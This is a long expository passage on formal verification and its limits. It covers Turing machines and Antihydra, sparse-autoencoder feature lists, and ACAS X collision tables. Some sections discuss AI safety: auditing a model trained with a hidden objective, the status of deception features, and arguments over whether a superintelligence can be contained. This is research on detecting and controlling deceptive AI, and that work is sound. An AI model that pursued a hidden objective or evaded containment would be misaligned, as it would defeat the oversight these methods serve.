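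For a large model, this bound is almost uninformative. The model can be in any of T^K states after K steps, and their probabilities add up to 1, so ε can be at most 1/T^K. For GPT-3, this limit on ε is about 10^−9628, and the bound stays close to 1 until the model has produced more than 10^9600 tokens. The model may settle much sooner, but the finiteness of its state space does not prove that it will.

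Finiteness helps even less with safety. Since every token always has a nonzero probability, a run can get from any prompt to any sequence of K tokens. A ban on any particular text of that length therefore fails, and no search is needed to show this. People want to know how probable the text is, and the theorem is not useful for working that out.

In practice, software often discards improbable tokens, for example by drawing only from the few most likely ones. Pethkar and colleagues mention this as a common way to keep extremely small probabilities from having any effect. Discarding tokens removes some transitions and may make some texts unreachable. Finding out which ones would require evaluating the network on a vast number of sequences or finding a shortcut.

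The three techniques for avoiding a list are of little use here. Partial-order reduction needs steps that do not affect one another, but each token can change the probabilities of every later token in the window. Symbolic methods and abstraction need a compact description of which sequences behave alike, and nobody has one for a large language model. Such a model does have finitely many states, but this guarantees almost nothing about what it will write.

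### Exact checks of smaller networks

Exact checking is more practical for a feedforward network, which turns an input into an output in a single pass, because a proof has to cover all its inputs but not endless runs. Engineers often quantize such networks by rounding their weights to numbers with only a few bits. A binarized network is the extreme case, in which each weight and internal signal takes one of two values.

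These networks are finite in every respect, but they have too many possible inputs to test each one. A classifier for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, about 10^236. Verifiers therefore translate the network and the property into constraints and use a solver to search for an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in question, even though nobody has listed them.

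Rounding replaces a continuum of possible numbers with a finite set, but this does not make verification easier in the worst case. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete for networks with weights of a fixed precision, as it is for networks with exact fractions as weights. A solution to an NP-complete problem (here, an input that breaks the property) is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. The result holds both for properties that consist of linear constraints and for properties in a richer language that can refer to individual bits.

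Alsmann and colleagues also consider networks whose weights are exact fractions but whose arithmetic is rounded to a given number of bits during evaluation. Earlier work had shown that verifying properties about individual bits is PSPACE-hard for these networks, so it is at least as hard as reachability for a system of many components. Alsmann and colleagues add upper bounds on the difficulty.

Research on binarized networks usually addresses the narrower question of whether a small change to one image can change the network's answer. If a change may flip up to five of 784 pixels, there are about 2.5 × 10^12 variants of each image. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) treats verification as a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) covers certified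 answers, which come with a proof that a separate program can check, much as it could check the visited set from a reachability search. An exact answer covers all permitted variants of one image, but a different image needs a new check.

A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can be simple enough to check on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers to output the largest of K numbers and sought to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy. The direct method is brute force, which means running the network on every possible input and counting the correct answers. For four numbers, each between 0 and 63, this takes 64^4 runs, or 16,777,216. For five numbers, it takes more than a billion.

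A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the network finds the largest number in its input by giving that number the most weight and copying it to the output. A proof might then compare the numbers two or three at a time and bound the effect of everything else. There are only 262,144 triples of numbers from 0 to 63, however long the input is. But each bound has to allow for the worst case, so the proof may guarantee a lower accuracy than the network has.

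Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. In these experiments, understanding partly replaced enumeration. The main obstacle was many small errors with no apparent structure. Brute force measures their combined effect, whereas a short proof must bound each one, and the bounds add up. Larger networks can accumulate many more such errors, so it is uncertain how far the method will scale.

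### Listing features instead of states

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) discusses listing a network's features rather than its states. A feature is something the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French", often as a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting these patterns overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap makes features hard to separate. If researchers could separate and list them all, they could make claims about every feature in the network, including that none is dangerous. This proposal is called enumerative safety.

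A list of a network's features would be far shorter than a list of its states, but it would also prove less. Even a network with only a million features, each either on or off, would have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of them, about 10^301,030. A complete list could show that the network has no feature of a certain kind, but to show that no combination of features produces a certain output, researchers would also need to know how the features affect one another.

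Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so finding a deception feature proves little. They suggest that researchers might instead aim for subtler claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation.

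The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then examine what each entry responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built dictionaries with up to 34 million entries for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 percent of them. Roughly 65 percent of that dictionary's entries were dead, meaning they responded to nothing in a large sample of text.

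Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same part of the model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting point. The dictionaries shared only about 30 percent of their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones miss, and that many entries can be split into others. An entry for Einstein, for example, splits into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If there is no fixed set of basic features, it is unclear what a complete list should include.

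In a position paper on feature consistency in sparse autoencoders, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the instability comes from the choice of method. They report that with a suitable design, dictionaries from different runs have an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. Two dictionaries may also differ because each has found a different part of a larger set of real features, in which case training more and larger dictionaries should gradually find the rest.

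Neither answer provides a way to tell when the list is complete. A reachability search is known to be complete once no transition leads out of the visited set. The closest equivalent for a dictionary is to check how much of the network's activity it fails to reproduce. Even if little activity is left over, it may contain the feature that matters, and a feature that is never active in the sample may not show up there.

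An incomplete dictionary can still help people find problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded all had access to the model's weights and training data, and sparse autoencoders were among the useful tools. An auditor can investigate a suspicious feature even if the dictionary is missing many others, but can't conclude from finding none that the model has no problems.

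## Finite controllers in unbounded environments

Premise 2 fails for language models because their lists of states are too long. Other controllers have a table as short as the gate's, but nobody can say what they will do because their environment has no limit on its size. The search of the gate's sixteen cases had to end because C and E were both finite. If E can keep growing, a search may keep finding new states forever.

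### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard example is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and a tape of cells that is infinite in both directions. In the simplest kind, each cell holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, the machine reads the cell under its head and looks up that symbol and its current state in the table. The entry gives the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. If the table has no entry for that combination, the machine halts.

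The table is the controller and the tape is its environment. The controller's input is the symbol under the head, and its outputs are the symbol it writes and the head's move. Computer scientists use "state" only for the controller's part. They call the state of the whole closed loop (the controller's state, the head's position and the tape's contents) a configuration. A machine with five states and two symbols has only ten table entries, but infinitely many configurations.

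Turing proved that no program can decide, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine halts. If such a program H existed, one could write a program D that takes any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H's output is yes and halts if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

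Some tables are universal, meaning they can simulate any other Turing machine if given the right starting tape. One such table has fifteen states and two symbols, or thirty entries. No program can decide for every starting tape whether this machine halts, even though its controller is fixed and anybody can read it.

The theorem rules out only a method that works in every case. It doesn't prevent people from finding out whether a particular machine halts on a particular tape. How often they can do so is an empirical question, and people have tested it thoroughly with a mathematical game.

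### Deciding every five-state machine

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver game in 1962. In it, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. Anyone who knew S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts on that tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. Therefore, no program can compute S(n) for every n. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

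*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) = 47,176,870. Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can be empty or hold one of twenty instructions, which gives 21^10 tables, about 16.7 trillion. Many differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never uses. The team therefore started with an empty table, ran it until it reached a missing entry, and made a copy for each useful way to fill that entry. Repeating this left 181,385,789 machines.

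The machines that halt were easy to identify, because a computer can simulate 47 million steps in moments. The team had to prove that the others run forever, so it wrote programs called deciders, which return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe one that looks for a configuration that occurs twice, and another that looks for a pattern that repeats exactly but further along the tape each time. A third works backwards from halting. The first 10,000 steps of one machine look extremely complex, but this decider proves that it never halts. The machine could halt only by reading a 0 in state C, and the decider reaches a contradiction three steps back from there.

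Nearly all the deciders in the final proof look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. The visited set of a reachability search is one such set. A decider's set can be infinite if it has a short description, and it may include configurations that never occur.

No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq (since renamed Rocq), the proof checker that verified the whole result, including the list of machines. The team determined whether each five-state machine halts when started on a blank tape, although they had no general method and could not know in advance that they would succeed.

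A table can also be complete and easy to follow without revealing what the machine does, as with the longest-running five-state machine that halts. Brubaker recounts in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* that the mathematician Pascal Michel worked out its behavior in 1993. In effect, the machine starts with x = 0 and repeatedly checks the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3, and if the remainder is 1, with (5x + 22)/3. It halts when the remainder is 2. A third of all numbers leave remainder 2, so one would expect the machine to check about three values before halting, but it checks fifteen, starting with 0, 6, 16 and 34 and ending with 12,284.

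### Antihydra

With six states, the method runs into problems that mathematicians do not know how to solve. The best-known case is a machine called Antihydra. This is its whole table, where R and L stand for right and left:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move R, go to B | write 1, move R, go to A |
| B | write 0, move L, go to C | write 1, move L, go to E |
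| C | write 1, move L, go to D | write 1, move L, go to C |
| D | write 1, move L, go to A | write 0, move L, go to B |
| E | write 1, move L, go to F | write 1, move R, go to E |
| F | halt | write 0, move R, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape. After eleven steps, it has written four 1s in a row and is in state E, with its head just to the right of them. From then on, it keeps returning to the same kind of configuration: a block of *a* 1s, a single 0, a block of *b* 1s, and the head at the right-hand end in state E. After the first eleven steps, *a* is 0 and *b* is 4.

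BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* derives what happens between one such configuration and the next. The machine shuttles back and forth, and each pass takes two 1s from the right-hand block and builds three new ones beyond it. The block therefore grows by about half. What happens at the end depends on whether b was even or odd:

- If b is even, a grows by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, a shrinks by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
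- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine reads a 0 in state F and halts.

| Rules applied | a | b | b is | Steps to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | even | 47 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | even | 111 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | even | 250 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | odd | 500 |
| 4 | 5 | 36 | even | 1,209 |
| 5 | 7 | 56 | even | 2,713 |

The left-hand block is a reserve that gains two for every even b and loses one for every odd b. Adding 4 to each b gives the simpler sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, and so on, where each number is one and a half times the last, rounded down. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point in this sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

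The machine almost certainly never halts. Suppose that odd and even numbers occur like independent flips of a fair coin. Let P(n) be the probability that a machine with n 1s in reserve eventually has to take a 1 when none are left. Then P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2), and the solution that fits is P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n+1), or about 0.618^(n+1). People have simulated 2^38 (about 275 billion) applications of the rules, by which time the reserve exceeds 2^37. The estimated probability of halting after that is below 10^−28,000,000,000.

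This is only an estimate, because the sequence is not random. A proof would have to rule out an improbable run of odd numbers at every later point, and nobody knows how to do that. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number x eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with x/2 when it is even and 3x + 1 when it is odd. Brubaker stresses that the two problems are not exactly linked, so solving one would not automatically solve the other, but they seem hard for similar reasons. Antihydra's sequence is also closely related to a long-standing open question about the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)^n.

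Researchers call machines like this Cryptids. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) notes that a Cryptid, unlike most undecided machines, has a mathematical description of the structure that makes it hard to decide. People understand Antihydra well but still cannot say whether it halts. Researchers estimate that another six-state Cryptid has about a 3 in 5 chance of settling into a drifting loop and a 2 in 5 chance of halting.

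### How much of the six-state problem remains

The number of undecided six-state machines has been falling fast. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, gives 964 on 8 September 2026 and 797 on 30 September, counting equivalent machines once, and attributes much of the progress to AI solvers. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 608 on 30 October. Antihydra was still undecided at the end of October, so the value of S(6) was also unknown. S(6) is at least as large as the number of steps one known six-state machine takes before halting. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, even a tower of exponents expressing that number would not fit in the universe.

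Better mathematics, from people or from AI, may well settle Antihydra. For some machines with more states, the standard axioms of mathematics, ZFC, cannot settle whether the machine halts. One such machine works through all the consequences of these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* explains why ZFC then cannot prove the value of S(n) for machines of that size either. If it could, it could also prove that the machine runs for more than S(n) steps, and therefore forever, which would prove that the axioms are consistent. In October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that 230 states are enough for such a machine, with a proof in Rocq. Its transition table has 460 entries and would fit on a few sheets of paper.

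These machines only write on a tape, but it is easy to connect one to a physical device. Suppose a computer with unlimited memory runs Antihydra and presses the motorized gate's button if Antihydra ever halts, and nobody else presses it. The gate's controller still has its sixteen rows, all listed and checked, but the gate will now open at some point if and only if Antihydra halts.

### Counters, continuous quantities and copies

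An environment need not look like a tape to cause this trouble. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that two counters are enough. Picture a robot with a finite table of rules and two bins that can hold any number of bolts. It can add a bolt to a bin, take one out and see whether a bin is empty. It can imitate any Turing machine, for these reasons:

1. Cut the tape at the head. Each half is a string of 0s and 1s, and one can read it as a binary number whose last digit is the cell nearest the head.
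2. Moving the head takes the last digit off one number and attaches it to the other. This means halving one number and doubling the other, perhaps adding 1.
3. A robot with a spare bin can double or halve the contents of another bin by moving bolts across in ones and twos. Three bins are therefore enough.
4. To manage with two, store the three contents x, y and z as the single number 2^x × 3^y × 5^z in one bin and keep the other as the spare. Adding a bolt to the first imaginary bin means doubling the real one, and that imaginary bin is empty if the number is odd.

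Therefore, no program can decide for every such robot whether it will ever reach a given state. The question is decidable if the robot has only one bin. It is also decidable with any number of bins if the robot cannot check whether they are empty, although the computation can then take an astronomically long time.

Other undecidability proofs often start from counter machines, including some for problems that experts had thought decidable. Larchey-Wendling reports in *The logic of Bunched Implications is undecidable, mechanized in Rocq* that researchers took this logic to be decidable for more than twenty years and published several "proofs" that it was. A proof that it is undecidable appeared in 2026, and one version starts from a kind of two-counter machine.

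Continuous quantities can also hold unlimited information, even within a small range. A hybrid automaton combines a finite set of modes with variables, such as temperature or position, that change smoothly while a mode lasts. In *A Theory of Timed Automata* (1994), Alur and Dill proved that a program can decide which modes are reachable if every variable is a clock, all the clocks run at the same speed, and the controller can only reset them and compare them with fixed numbers. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (1998), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues found that the problem becomes undecidable if just one variable can run at two different speeds. Such systems can store the count n as the value 1/2^n, so adding one means halving the value. A water tank one metre deep could hold any count this way if its level could be measured with perfect precision.

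A third source of unboundedness is the number of participants. A team may want to prove that a communication protocol works for any number of computers, each with the same finite table. A system of thirty computers is finite and can be checked exhaustively, but a proof for thirty does not cover thirty-one. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, proved that no program can decide in general whether every member of such a family has a given property. Suzuki (1988) extended the result to rings of identical processes. Each process can store one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and a message passed around the ring can represent the machine's head. A ring of n processes can then simulate the machine until the machine needs more than n cells, so some ring reaches the halting state if and only if the machine halts.

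Restrictions help here too. In *Reasoning about Rings*, Emerson and Namjoshi (1995) considered rings of processes that pass around a token carrying no information. They proved that, for several kinds of property, checking a ring with a handful of processes is enough to determine whether the property holds in every larger ring.

### Language models with external memory

Zekri and colleagues proved that a language model with a fixed context window has finitely many states, but their theorem does not cover models that also write to an external memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, studied that case with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model. A simple program stores pieces of the model's output under labels and uses the stored text to assemble the next prompt. With randomness switched off, the model always gives the same answer to the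 same prompt. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make the model carry out the rules of a fifteen-state universal Turing machine, with no change to its weights.

To prove that this works, Schuurmans only had to check the model's answers on the finite set of prompts that can come up. The check covered everything the controller does in this arrangement. Because the model answered every prompt correctly, the behavior of the whole system is undecidable.

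Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They let the model's text grow without limit and moved the context window along it, so the model reads old text at one end and adds new text at the other. With a single system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied each of 2,027 rewriting rules that together simulate a universal Turing machine.

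Both constructions use carefully designed prompts, and an assistant that keeps notes in a file will seldom behave like a universal computer. Many questions about such an assistant may be easy to answer, but a proof that the model alone is finite no longer helps, because the notes are part of the closed loop and can keep growing.

### Is containing a superintelligence undecidable?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the halting problem to argue that no containment procedure can read an AI's program and a description of the world and always decide correctly whether running the program would harm people. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any Turing machine that is harmless to run, we could write a program that first runs the machine and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when the machine halts, so the containment procedure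 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is harmful, but a cautious operator does not need such a procedure. Just as the busy beaver deciders can answer "unknown", an operator could refuse to run any program that has not been proved harmless. This policy would reject some harmless programs, but it would never admit a harmful one as long as the proofs' assumptions about the world are correct. Computability theory does not settle the more important question of whether any useful and highly capable AI could pass such a test. The proof also does not depend on intelligence, and it applies equally to an unintelligent program whose last line is harmful.

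In their reply, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, De Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that designers instead build AIs from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. They also want a guarantee that the AI always reaches a final state after finitely many steps. Alignment should then follow from how engineers build the system, without anyone having to establish it afterwards for a model of unknown design.

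They are right that designers can choose which programs to build, and this is the best answer to the undecidability argument. Requiring programs to halt helps less than their title suggests. Take any Turing machine M and write a program that reads a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether M halts. A fixed limit on input length makes the question decidable, because there are then finitely many runs and each one ends, but there can still be far too many to try.

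Halting also does not limit what happens afterwards. A program that sends a single "drive shut" signal and stops within a millisecond fully meets the requirement to halt, but the gate keeps moving after the program stops.

### The objection that the physical world is finite

No real tape is endless, and a bounded region of space with bounded energy probably has only finitely many distinguishable states. On this view, the theorems above describe machines that cannot be built. A machine with n states and a tape of m binary cells has at most n × m × 2^m configurations. A program can simulate the machine until it halts, repeats a configuration or reaches the end of the tape, one of which must happen.

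The objection fully holds for Antihydra. Its right-hand block grows by half each time the rules apply, so after about 450 applications it would contain more 1s than there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80. Simulations have gone hundreds of millions of times further without reaching a halt. Antihydra would therefore run out of room on any physically possible tape before it could halt, which is enough to tell an engineer whether the gate will open.

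Other machines can take far too long to simulate. With six states and a tape of only 300 cells, there are about 3.7 × 10^93 configurations, and a machine might pass through a large share of them before it halts or starts to loop. The five-state machine that starts to loop after 5.41 × 10^51 steps would take more than 10^35 years to reach that point at a billion steps per second. Researchers know about the loop only because they found a way to reason about it. In a finite environment, a machine's behavior can be decided in principle, but perhaps not in time to be useful. The results of Demri and colleagues on systems of many components show how discouraging the worst case can be.

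A finite model also needs a definite bound, and somebody has to know that the bound is right. A proof that a protocol works for up to 1,000 computers does not cover a network of 1,001. Engineers often prefer an unbounded model because a proof about it covers every size.

### Proofs that hold in an unbounded environment

None of this affects guarantees about outputs. Antihydra's table shows that the machine changes a 1 into a 0 only in states D and F. Reading six entries confirms this for every tape and for runs of any length. Likewise, the check of the gate's controller covered every possible reading, so the controller never sends "drive shut" when the beam reads blocked, even if the computer that presses its button is unpredictable and has unlimited memory.

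A guarantee about effects is possible too, if somebody can find a set of configurations that is larger than the true one but easier to describe. Consider a machine with two states and these rules, starting in state A on a blank tape:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move L, go to B | write 1, move R, go to A |
| B | write 1, move R, go to A | write 1, move L, go to B |

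The machine runs forever and never repeats a configuration, so no search could list them all. We can still prove that the 1s on its tape never have a gap between them. The proof uses the set of configurations in which the 1s, if there are any, form a single unbroken block and the head is on the block or on a cell next to it. The machine starts in this set because its tape is blank. When it reads a 1, it leaves the 1 in place and moves one cell, so the head is still on the block or next to it. When it reads a 0, it writes a 1, which starts the block or extends it by one cell, and then moves one cell, which again leaves the head on the block or next to it. Every step therefore keeps the machine in the set, where no configuration has a gap.

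The set also includes configurations that never occur, such as state A just to the left of a long block. As with any permissive model, the extra configurations do no harm as long as the set is sound, meaning it includes everything that can happen. Engineers model physical surroundings the same way when they assume, for example, that an approaching aircraft may accelerate in any direction up to some limit.

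Some true guarantees have no proof of this kind. No program can solve the halting problem, but one could if every machine that runs forever had such a set, with a description that a program could check. It would simulate the machine while trying one description after another. A set can also be sound but too coarse to be useful. For the gate wired to Antihydra, it is sound to assume that the button may give any reading, but this assumption allows presses that will probably never happen, so it cannot prove that the gate stays shut.

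## Replacing continuous space with a finite grid: aircraft collision avoidance

Premise 3 is that what holds of the list also holds of the real device. An engineer can confirm this for the gate by comparing a chip and a few wires with sixteen rows. It is harder to confirm when the listed states stand for positions and speeds, because an aircraft can fly at any altitude and a list can contain only some altitudes. ACAS X, a well-studied case, is a family of systems that warn pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and advise them how to avoid it. Its advice comes from a finite table, and researchers have compared that table with a mathematical proof at hundreds of billions of grid points.

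### How engineers made the table

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners have to carry and which follows rules that experts wrote by hand. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the designers of ACAS X instead described the problem as a Markov decision process and had a computer work out the best response. Such a process has four parts:

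- States. For vertical advice, a state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the two are close horizontally.
- Actions. These are the available advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".
- Transition probabilities. The model assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates at random and that the pilot responds after a random delay.
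- Rewards and penalties. A collision carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one, because needless alerts distract pilots.

The computer solves this problem before any aircraft takes off, using a method called dynamic programming:

1. Replace the continuous range of states with a finite grid.
2. Begin with the states in which no time is left, where it is clear whether the aircraft collide.
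3. Go back one time step. Score each action in each state by averaging the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracting any penalty. The value of a state is the score of its best action.
4. Repeat until every state has a score for every action, and store the scores in a table.

In flight, the aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. ACAS X therefore interpolates by averaging the scores at the surrounding grid points, giving nearer points more weight. It also averages over several possible states because its sensors are imperfect. It then adjusts the scores for factors the table omits, such as the danger of descending near the ground, and issues the advisory with the best score.

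### Where an advisory is provably safe

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined run 13, a version for airliners that was still in development. Run 13's score table combines two sub-tables. The smaller covers horizontal motion and timing and has 698,819 points, one for each combination of 187 relative speeds, 37 angles and 101 distances. The larger covers vertical motion and has 38,053,125 points, with 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft and 33 possibilities for the previous advisory and the pilot's response to it. These seven quantities have 648,591,384,375 possible combinations.

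When a pilot faces one intruder, Run 13 can issue one of sixteen vertical advisories or report "clear of conflict", which requires no action. A near mid-air collision occurs when the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft. The forbidden zone around the aircraft is therefore shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet thick.

No advisory can prevent every near-collision, since two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to keep them apart. The team therefore worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid the intruder.

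Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the pilot responds at once. In the model, the aircraft accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, until it reaches that rate, which takes at most 3.1 seconds. After that, it has gained at least 25t − 39 feet by t seconds after the advisory. An intruder that starts r feet away, flying level at the original altitude and closing head-on at 400 feet per second, comes within 500 feet horizontally after (r − 500)/400 seconds. By then the aircraft must have climbed more than 100 feet, which takes at most about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts more than about 2,700 feet away.

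In general, if the intruder starts at distance r and relative height h and closes at speed v, a climb advisory is safe when

for every time t ≥ 0: |r − vt| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100,

where H(t) is the lowest height at which a compliant pilot could be. Pilots may climb faster than the advisory requires, but this only takes them further above the intruder.

A computer cannot try every t, so the team wrote a longer formula that needs only ordinary arithmetic on the current state. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems with both discrete decisions and continuous motion, to prove that the two formulas are equivalent. They also proved that no near-collision occurs in the model as long as every advisory satisfies the formula when ACAS X issues it. These proofs treat positions and speeds as symbols, so they cover the full continuous range of values.

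People had to guide the proofs because reachability for such hybrid systems is undecidable in general. Better tools have since reduced the work. Transferring the safety theorem from the first formula to the second originally took over 200 proof commands, but Prebet and Platzer (2026) did it with 16 in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*.

### Comparing the table with the safe regions

The team then compared the table's advisory with the safe regions at every grid point, excluding only a newly added advisory for encounters with several intruders. They ran the comparison for a pilot who responds immediately and for one who takes three seconds to respond.

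| Pilot's response | Points that are safe or unresolvable | Points that are counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 633.0 billion, or 97.6% | 15.6 billion, or 2.4% |
| After three seconds | 633.4 billion, or 97.7% | 15.2 billion, or 2.3% |

A point is a counterexample if the table's advisory is not provably safe but another advisory is. A point is unresolvable if no advisory is provably safe, so the 97.7 percent figure is not the share of points at which the aircraft is safe.

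The longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports counterexamples and unresolvable points separately. Its comparison covers only the roughly 196 billion points at which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Depending on the pilot model, 14.8 to 15.5 billion of these points (about 8 percent) were counterexamples, and another 10.4 to 13.5 billion were unresolvable.

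In one counterexample from the 2015 study, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, and is descending at the same rate. If both continued, the aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft pass with 67 feet of vertical separation. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began improving.

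Many other counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X can correct an advisory later. Jeannin and colleagues narrowed the count to points where a provably safe sequence of advisories existed but a later advisory might come too late. This reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million. The developers received these cases to use in stress tests.

### Which way the assumptions lean

The comparison rests on assumptions that do not all push the result in the same direction.

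| Assumption | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The intruder flies straight at constant speed | Too favorable: a turn or climb can bring it into the aircraft's path. It can also make a counterexample harmless. |
| The system knows all positions and speeds exactly | Too favorable |
| The pilot complies, promptly and firmly enough | Too favorable |
| Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity | Too strict: few pilots would do the worst possible thing |
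| The pilot follows the first advisory forever (2015 study) | Too strict: ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it |
| ACAS X makes no adjustments to the scores in flight | Could go either way |

A "safe" verdict therefore does not cover an intruder that turns, and a counterexample is not necessarily a collision that would happen.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They modelled the encounter as a game in which two pilots decide independently, and proved that from certain regions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids colliding with the intruder. They still had to limit how sharply the intruder can accelerate, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Their theorem is also weaker than the earlier one in that it proves only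 that a safe manoeuvre exists, whereas the earlier one covers every way of complying with the advisory.

### Danger between two safe grid points

The comparison covers only the grid points, which can be far apart. Run 13's grid has points for intruders 2,000 and 2,400 feet above the aircraft but none in between. Suppose the aircraft flies level and an intruder approaches head-on from 33,000 feet away, closing at 1,000 feet per second and descending at 4,000 feet per minute. All these values are on the grid. If neither pilot changes course, the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally from 32.5 to 33.5 seconds later. During that second, the intruder's total descent increases from 2,167 to 2,233 feet.

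| Intruder's starting height | Height relative to the aircraft as they pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet (grid point) | 167 to 233 feet below | safe |
| 2,200 feet (not on the grid) | 33 feet above to 33 feet below | near-collision |
| 2,400 feet (grid point) | 233 to 167 feet above | safe |

Staying on course is safe from both grid points, but it leads to a near-collision from any starting height between about 2,067 and 2,333 feet. ACAS X might well prevent this, because it checks the table again every second and the grid has points every 50 feet once the two aircraft are within 400 feet of each other in altitude. But the safe results at the two grid points are not evidence that it would.

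Interpolation can also produce advice that neither neighbouring grid point would give. Here are invented scores for three advisories, where higher is better:

| Advisory | First grid point | Halfway between | Second grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
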